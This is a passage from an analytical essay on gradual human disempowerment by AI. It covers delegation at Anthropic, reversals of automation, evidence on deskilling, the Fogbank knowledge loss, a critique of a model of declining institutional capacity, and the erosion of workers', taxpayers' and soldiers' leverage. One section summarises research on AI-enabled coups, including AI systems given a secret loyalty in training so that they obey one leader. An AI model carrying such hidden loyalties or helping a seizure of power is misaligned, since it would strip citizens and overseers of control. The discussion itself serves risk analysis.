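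Some economists doubt that markets get stuck so easily. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example. They found the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout weak, and argued that when an alternative is much better, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch. This is a good reason to doubt many stories of lock-in, but it applies less well to gradual disempowerment. The benefit of restoring human control would go mostly to the public, and an entrepreneur who organised the switch would find it hard to charge them for it.

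### When the remedy creates a new dependence

Attempts to repair the damage can also make the transfer of work harder to undo. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. Their main example is a state that taxes AI profits and distributes the money to people who have lost their wages. This solves the immediate problem, but a government that no longer relies on taxing people's work already has less reason to listen to them, and now they also depend on it for their income.

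The same can happen with culture. If AI-made propaganda or addictive entertainment harms people, they might ask the state to regulate what AI systems publish. That would give the state more power over what citizens read and believe, including about the state itself. Giving voters more control over the government would help limit this power, but it would also give propaganda that had swayed voters more influence over the government.

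These steps are hard to undo because people come to depend on the state payments meant as a remedy. Those who live on a payment are unlikely to vote to abolish it, and someone who fears losing it may hesitate to join a protest. A payment that the government cannot easily withdraw would be safer. For example, if citizens owned shares in AI companies directly, the government would have to confiscate their property to put financial pressure on them. They would still rely on the courts to protect that property.

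People who depend on the state can still have political power. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that arises if the payments grow while elections and other checks on government weaken, so the damage from this ratchet depends a good deal on what happens to the other ratchets.

### How far delegation has gone at Anthropic

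AI companies hand work to AI earlier than most companies do, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

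AI is also doing more research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from nothing in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. About 90% of the work was "in collaboration", meaning that Claude did large pieces under close human direction. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering.

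The figures are a poor guide to how much faster the company works. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus puts the average engineer's daily code in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. In June, Anthropic put the second-quarter figure at eight times that level, and thought even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast.

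The percentage of work done by AI doesn't measure how hard it would be for people to take that work back. Two companies could each have AI write 90% of their code, and engineers at one might be able to take over right away while nobody at the other understood how the code worked.

Other details in Anthropic's reports are more informative, though mixed. If AI makes research less than twice as fast, giving it up would at first cut the pace by less than half, provided that the staff could still do the work. Some of the extra code is also work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, those errors would presumably have gone unfixed.

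But the new code would remain if the AI were gone, and people would have to maintain all of it. At 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer adds as much code in three months as would have taken more than eleven years at the 2024 pace. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks don't show how typical this is, but they are more direct evidence than the 90% figure of whether people could take the work back.

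### Reversals so far

Some organisations have already moved work back from AI to people. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was partial, because Klarna also kept the assistant.

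Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant, and offered to let the staff keep them.

These reversals cost little. The bank changed its mind within weeks, while the people who knew the work were still there, so its cost of return was close to zero instead of the 60 in the invoice example. Klarna still had human agents, and customer service workers are easy to recruit. Both firms had a reason to go back before the price of AI rose, because the AI was doing the job worse than expected. Competition also favored going back, since a company with unhappy customers loses them to its rivals.

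These reversals disprove the strongest version of the ratchet claim, that delegation can't be undone even at the first step. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the AI worked well. A bank whose voice bot satisfied every caller would have had no commercial reason to keep the 45 employees, and after ten years it might have had no former staff available to rehire.

Schools come closer to such a test. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students (*Education Week*, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). The districts acted without waiting for the software to fail or become expensive. Each could decide for hundreds of schools, so no school had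 to worry that others nearby would keep using AI. Districts also don't risk going out of business if students work more slowly without it.

Enforcing the policy may be harder than announcing it, since a district has little control over what students do at home. But New York has changed course before. It blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the restriction that May. It could do both easily because its teachers and classrooms had stayed in place.

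## How human skills and institutional knowledge are lost, and how long they take to rebuild

Taking work back from AI is harder when the people who used to do it have left or forgotten how. Experienced workers lose skills they stop using, newcomers may never learn them, and an organisation that breaks up a team loses knowledge nobody wrote down. Some of these losses take much longer to repair than others. An experienced doctor may only need some practice, while a new doctor needs years of training from people who still know the work. If a team has dispersed, a new one may have to rediscover how to do the job.

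### Skills that fade

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill after long reliance on AI. Each decision to let AI do a task may be reasonable, but together these decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill. In principle, this is the simplest loss to repair, because people can start practising again. It is also the easiest to notice, because they can compare their current results with earlier ones.

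The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspicious spots on the screen, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

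That is a large drop for three months, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt that lost skill explains it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

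The Polish doctors were also still using AI in their other examinations, so the study cannot show whether they would recover without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, their results before and after AI were practically the same.

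Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, but they did not measure how well their own doctors worked unaided during the months with AI. Those doctors' skill could have dipped and recovered, or never dipped at all. A small lasting loss is also possible, since the experienced doctors' odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

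A three-year Japanese study found no decline in unaided detection either, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Older evidence from aviation suggests that some parts of a skill last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite years of using autopilot, but many had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. Keeping track of a situation and what to do next is probably the more important skill for taking back control of a bank or a ministry.

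### Skills that newcomers never learn

Practice will not restore a skill that someone never learned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. (Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI's code.

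The four programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial is weak evidence of what someone would know after a year in the job.

A much larger experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave nearly a thousand high school students AI tutors for mathematics practice. Fan's (2026) review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable harm. This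 is the best evidence that the design of the software matters, because the researchers decided which students got which tutor.

Adults can perform worse without AI after only minutes of using it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first fractions experiment, the researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who had worked alone, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI had helped some weaker participants avoid exclusion. When they repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start, the gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with scores of 71% and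 77%.

In the repeat, people who said they had asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants could skip problems and earned nothing extra for solving more, so part of the gap may be annoyance at losing a convenient tool, which would presumably wear off. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Players who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

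Few trials run long enough to show whether an effect lasts. PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* reports on one that did. In it, 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods, and 85 of them took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%. Nearly a third of the students are missing from that comparison, and the test covered only what they remembered from one course of study, which is narrower than the skills of a profession.

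Other results suggest that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading. The gains in test scores lasted for students who used AI to explain things. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later.

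Differences in what people ask AI to do may explain much of the disagreement between these trials. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached the big international contests, which forbid AI. The two groups might have used AI for different things, but the study was observational, so differences in motivation could also account for the result.

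This evidence does not show that a whole generation is failing to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the recent trials do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill, and Fan thinks the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction. The question still matters a great deal for reversing disempowerment. When machines took over work in the past, societies usually recovered because the next generation learned to do something else, and they would lose that way of recovering if AI weakened learning itself.

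### When training stops before the jobs do

Skills are also lost when nobody trains newcomers. This can begin years before AI can do the work, because the value of training depends on how long people expect the job to last.

Suppose a course takes four years, costs $200,000 including lost earnings, and afterwards adds $40,000 a year to what a person earns. A graduate must work five years to recover the cost, so anyone who starts today needs the job to last at least nine years. If people expect AI to take over the job in eight, they will stop enrolling now, although employers will need staff for all eight of those years. An employer who pays for the training must make the same calculation, and also risks that a trained worker may leave for a competitor.

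The shortage would appear slowly. If careers last 30 years and the staff are evenly spread in age, about 73% of them will remain after eight years without recruits. By then the least experienced person will have been in the job for eight years, and nobody will have taught a beginner since.

The forecast could also be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training radiologists and still needed them five years later. So professions do not always act on such predictions, which gives some protection against the problem.

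Junior staff have also traditionally covered part of the cost of their training by doing routine work for low wages while they learned. If AI does that work for even less, the firm has to pay the full cost of training them or not train them. Fan cites several economists who have begun to model this, and two studies that found junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI. Firms also cut junior hiring when they expect a downturn or have recently hired too many people, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI. If the fall lasts long, though, a country that later wants experienced staff will have fewer of them, whatever the cause.

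### Knowledge that a team takes with it

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that much of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning they had learned it from experience and could not fully write it down. If a generation passed without anyone designing or testing a weapon, later designers might have all the documents and still have to reinvent part of the work.

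MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed to countries that needed years to build their first atomic bomb even with help. Britain took about five years, from 1947 to 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, which took the United States about three. Britain also had much less money to spend, so tacit knowledge can explain only part of the delay.

The United States later had to recover some of this knowledge itself. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead that submarines carry, and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or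 left.

The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and develop a substitute for Fogbank. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. The pilot plant lost its funding to other programmes in 2003. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time.

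The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble. The $69 million excludes the cost of building the new Fogbank plant and is about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the agency then expected the W76 programme to cost.

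The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a reply in which the agency denied that anyone had forgotten the recipe. The agency blamed the trouble on the dismantling of the plant and on retirements, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Production had worked since the spring of 2008, about eight years after the programme began. The Center thought poor planning was as much to blame as lost expertise, and the history of the pilot plant supports this.

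Los Alamos, one of the laboratories involved, published its own account, "Lost Knowledge Regained", which Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* brought to wider attention. The problem was that modern methods cleaned an ingredient more thoroughly than the old ones had, and removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

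Restoring celestial navigation was much easier. The US Navy wound down its teaching of how to find a ship's position from the sun and stars between the late 1990s and 2006, because satellite navigation was much better. It later began to worry about attacks on the satellites and computers, and brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. The method was in textbooks, many older officers had learned it, and the academy that trains merchant ship officers had never stopped teaching it.

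Both recoveries relied on people outside the team that had lost the knowledge. The Navy had the merchant academy, and the Fogbank effort could call on the national laboratories and private industry. That help might not be available if most employers gave the same work to AI around the same time. For example, a bank whose staff can no longer assess loans can hire people from another bank only if staff there still have the skill.

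### Sahoo's model of declining capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to calculate how quickly governments would lose the ability to do without AI. It assumes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In this scenario, officials respond to whatever crisis is most visible, and experts on long-term problems leave or are moved to emergency work. AI takes over more decisions, so the remaining people get less practice making them.

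Capacity in the model means an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. It shrinks every year:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If AI makes every decision and nobody uses the old skills, an institution would keep 83% of its capacity each year (1 − 0.08 − 0.09 = 0.83), leaving about 16% after ten years. Sahoo argues that below some threshold a government would no longer rebuild, because the money would always seem better spent on AI. In the simulation, capacity falls below this threshold after 18 years, plus or minus 3.

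Sahoo also tests remedies. Public registers for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems together delay the threshold to 25 years, plus or minus 4. Protected budgets for long-term experts delay it to 38 years, plus or minus 5. Only a package that adds compulsory human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers between business, politics and culture leads to recovery. Sahoo concludes that ordinary safeguards delay the outcome but do not change it.

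Most of this conclusion follows from the form of the equation, which has no term that lets capacity grow. The best an institution can do is keep its capacity constant, by delegating nothing and using all its skills. With any constant amount of delegation, however small, capacity falls towards zero and eventually crosses every threshold. A threshold was therefore almost certain to appear under slow, medium and fast rates of loss, though Sahoo takes its appearance under all three as a sign of robustness. The recovery under the full package cannot come from this equation.

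The threshold is also an assumption from outside the equation, which is the same above and below it. Sahoo doesn't specify its value, but if capacity reaches it after 18 years of full delegation and disuse, the threshold is about 3.5% of the original capacity. Other values would give very different dates.

| Threshold, as a share of original capacity | Year in which capacity falls below it |
|---|---|
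| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 3.5% | 18 |
| 1% | 25 |

The dates for the other scenarios do not fit a single threshold either. In the slow scenario, capacity shrinks by at most 5% a year, so it would take at least 65 years to fall to 3.5% of its starting level, but Sahoo reports 40 to 50 years.

The evidence for the two rates is weak. One source for the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month is "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", a 2009 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues. It is about how people forget words over seconds, and it argues against decay. One source for how organisations lose ability when staff change is an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. The units are also wrong. Sahoo uses monthly losses of this size to support a yearly loss of 9%, but a skill that fades by 10% a month loses 72% in a year.

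A case study of the US budget is of little help because its figures don't match actual federal spending. It reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or 86% of federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024, or 52%. Those figures imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion in both years, but the actual budget was about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and well over $6 trillion in 2024.

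### Adding a term for rebuilding

These faults are reason to disregard the 18-year figure, but they don't show that institutions keep their skills. A small change to the equation shows how much the result depends on rebuilding.

If AI makes every decision but a government trains enough people each year to restore 0.6% of its original capacity, capacity stays above 3.5% of its original level indefinitely. Restoring 5% a year makes it level off at 29%. The government still loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, but that loss gets smaller as capacity shrinks, so a modest amount of training eventually offsets it.

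Assuming a fixed amount of training is too optimistic if the number of teachers is also falling. An alternative is to assume that experts train their successors, that a profession with few experts left can grow by 30% a year, and that this growth rate falls in proportion as the profession fills up. With full delegation, capacity then settles at about 43%. If growth could never exceed 17% a year, capacity would still fall to zero, as Sahoo expects. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast a profession can train new experts, which the model leaves out.

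The same assumption gives a rough estimate of recovery time. In the table, a government trains nobody while AI does all the work, then takes back all the work and starts teaching at the 30% rate.

| Years of full delegation | Capacity left | Years to rebuild to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 2 |
| 10 | 16% | 6 |
| 15 | 6% | 10 |
| 20 | 2% | 14 |

Each further five years of delegation adds four years to the recovery, with no sudden change at year 18. Under the working definition, a government that allowed ten years to restore half its capacity would pass its point of no return just after year 15, while one that allowed 14 years could wait until year 20. A government would have to add this rebuilding time to any other delay to work out how much warning it needed.

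The 30% figure is invented, and real professions differ widely. The size of the profession also matters. In a profession of 10,000, a capacity of 3.5% is 350 people, enough to staff several schools. In a team of 20 it is less than one person, and anyone who tries to restart the work will, like the Fogbank engineers, have a few old records and a process that does not work.

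## What happens to human bargaining power when workers, taxpayers and soldiers are no longer needed

People have leverage when others depend on their work, taxes, service or consent. Without that leverage, a country could keep every skill it needs to take work back from AI and still be unable to make anyone give the work back. In the working definition, losing leverage lowers R by removing actions, because a group that nobody needs can still ask for control but cannot force others to give it up.

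### How a threat loses its force

Leverage is a threat to withhold something, and it works when carrying out the threat would hurt the other side more than giving in. If a strike would cost an employer $10 million and the strikers want $4 million, the employer does better to pay. If AI could keep enough of the business running to prevent 70% of the loss, the strike would cost only $3 million, and the employer could refuse and wait.

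More generally, let L be what the strike would cost without AI, s the share of that loss AI can prevent, and C the cost of the demand. The threat works only while

(1 − s) × L > C, which means s < 1 − C/L

People can therefore lose bargaining power before AI replaces them completely. In the example, the demand loses its force once AI can prevent 60% of the loss, whereas a demand for $1 million would keep its force until AI could prevent 90%. People would lose the power to win large concessions before small ones, and returning a whole function to human control would be a very large concession.

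### Strikes

In August 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work soon had most flights running again. They were fewer than the strikers, but they covered enough of the work to give the government the years it needed to rebuild the workforce.

To do the same, AI would have to take over the strikers' tasks at short notice and keep doing them without help from the strikers' colleagues. Deployed systems can do this for some work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a strike by people who only typed code would achieve little there. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. But Commonwealth Bank's voice bot could not cover for 45 customer service staff, and no robot on the market can do the whole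 job of a nurse or an electrician. Office workers will probably lose their leverage well before workers in hospitals and on building sites do. People who do the last tasks machines can't do may even gain leverage for a time, as in economic models where wages rise before they collapse.

Workers can also use their leverage to protect it. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the following February forbids fully automated port equipment. It runs until 2030, when they will have to bargain again with whatever leverage they still have.

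Consumers can threaten a boycott, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. But most consumers earn that money by working, so people who lose their wages have less spending to withhold.

### Taxes

Democratic governments could not collect most taxes by force alone. In Britain, millions of people did not pay the poll tax that Margaret Thatcher's government introduced in 1989 and 1990, and her successor's government replaced it. Open refusal is harder when employers deduct tax before paying wages, but people can still work less, hide income or emigrate. A government that depends on taxing their earnings also has reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content.

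This threat loses its force when AI companies earn enough taxable profit to replace the taxes people pay, and they are a long way from that. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so even taking all of Anthropic's revenue, not just a share of its profit, would replace little more than 1% of the government's income. Other companies also profit from AI, but governments still get most of their revenue from taxing people.

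Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions supplied about 25% of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax about 24%, and corporate income tax about 12%. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes together brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. These figures slightly overstate how much governments depend on wages, because investors and pensioners pay income tax too, but they also leave out the sales taxes workers pay when they spend their wages.

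Labour's share of income has fallen, but not by much. Kulveit and colleagues say that it stayed around 60% of US output for over a century. Recent figures are lower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated the worldwide share at about 52% in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points in twenty years. These measures treat self-employed people differently, so their levels are not comparable. Most of the decline came before companies used generative AI widely.

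An invented example shows how a larger fall in labour's share of income would affect a government's dependence on its workers. An economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, which gives it 18 + 6 = 24. As labour's share falls, the government raises the tax on capital to keep its revenue at 24. The last column shows how much revenue it would lose if a quarter of workers managed to pay no tax.

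| Labour's share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Tax rate on capital | Wage taxes as share of revenue | Revenue lost to the tax strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 15% | 75% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 12 | 12 | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 6 | 18 | 22.5% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 22.5 | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

The government can maintain its revenue with only a modest rise in the tax on capital, because capital income grows as wages shrink. But the same tax strike that would once have caused a crisis would now barely reduce revenue. The leverage workers lose passes to whoever pays the tax on capital. If five companies split the 22.5 in the bottom row equally, each would pay three times as much as the entire workforce, and the finance minister would take seriously a threat by any of them to move abroad.

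In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and mentions Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's limited influence rests more on their ability to refuse work or rebel.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already live on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. The argument is that a ruler with oil money doesn't need to tax citizens, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less to bargain with. The ruler can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on AI profits to behave similarly.

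Early statistical evidence supported the argument. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. He also found signs that low taxes and high government spending weakened demands for democracy, and that oil money paid for larger security forces.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that relying on oil and minerals makes countries more authoritarian. Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because the Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian in the long run as they relied more on these resources. If anything, greater reliance was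 associated with slightly more democracy.

In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the effect of oil wealth on democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised the industry, and after about 1980 oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This finding is more useful for AI because it suggests that a state has to control the money before it can stop depending on its citizens. A country that uses AI sold by foreign companies might get very little of the profit.

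Norway is the standard example of an oil state that stayed democratic. It had a parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil. It puts the government's oil income into a fund now worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend only about 3% of it a year. Having strong institutions before the oil seems to have helped. But Norway is a weak test of what happens when a state stops needing its people, because the fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget and Norwegians pay for most of the rest through some of the highest taxes in the world.

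Venezuela is a less reassuring case. It had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and it became steadily more authoritarian during an oil boom. The evidence as a whole suggests that money from outside helps rulers stay in power, but it does not show that such money usually destroys an established democracy.

The Gulf states also complicate the argument. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have few political rights. Citizens, whose work matters much less, live comfortably. Workers who are needed as a group have little power if employers can replace any one of them and the police can deport anyone who organises.

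Oil revenue replaces only taxes. Every oil state still needs people to serve in its army and run its ministries, so evidence from oil states may understate what would happen if AI replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

### War and the vote

Governments have needed soldiers as well as money, and the sociologist Charles Tilly put this need at the centre of his history *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers who wanted to fight wars had to get money and men from people who were reluctant to give up either. Some rulers used force. Others found it easier to bargain, and conceded courts, assemblies and eventually wider rights in return. In 1918, after four years of total war, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, which fits this pattern.

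Tilly did not think rulers always gave representation to the people they needed. Russia's rulers conscripted serfs for centuries without giving them a vote. Where cities and merchants controlled the money, rulers had to offer more.

Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from people it no longer called up. Rights can therefore outlast one of the needs that helped create them by at least half a century, which suggests that military need alone did not keep them in place. However, both countries still needed most adults as workers and taxpayers, so their history doesn't show whether rights would last if all of these needs disappeared.

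### Officials and soldiers who refuse

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Although Kapp had soldiers, he could not govern without civil servants, and he gave up after about four days.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders does not always stop a ruler. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government put him on trial and sent other commanders, who obeyed. A ruler can overcome some refusals as long as enough other people are willing to obey, and AI would provide more substitutes for those who refuse.

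*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, warn others or change sides. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would need only those systems to obey. The paper warns that developers or heads of state could build AI systems that obey them personally, either openly or through a secret loyalty added in training.

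They discuss a sudden seizure of power, but the same protection could erode without a coup. A government might automate border patrols one year and riot control a few years later, each time to save money or keep officers out of danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to avoid doing too much harm to the communities its police and soldiers come from. Each automated unit would weaken that constraint.

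Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A law-abiding robot might be harder to bribe or frighten than a young conscript, so it could be a better safeguard than human conscience, as long as nobody who would benefit from its obedience can retrain it. Whoever controls an AI model could change every copy at once, which a general can't do with the consciences of human soldiers.

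To remove this form of leverage completely, AI would have to watch a population, identify opponents, arrest them, hold territory, and maintain the equipment needed for all of this. Watching is the easiest of these tasks to automate. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 people and had well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. With today's language models, a very small staff could read and sort as many letters and phone calls as the secret police did.

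Physical force is much harder to automate. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves to a target in the last part of their flight, but large numbers of people still have to build, launch, repair and supply them. No country's police could clear a square or search a city without human officers. Officials' work is somewhere in between. AI can draft their letters and assess applications, but in most ministries a person still signs important decisions and could refuse to.

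### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding with China that appears to preserve a human role in the use of force. He said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. In the same interview Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would let an AI system order a small raid by itself.

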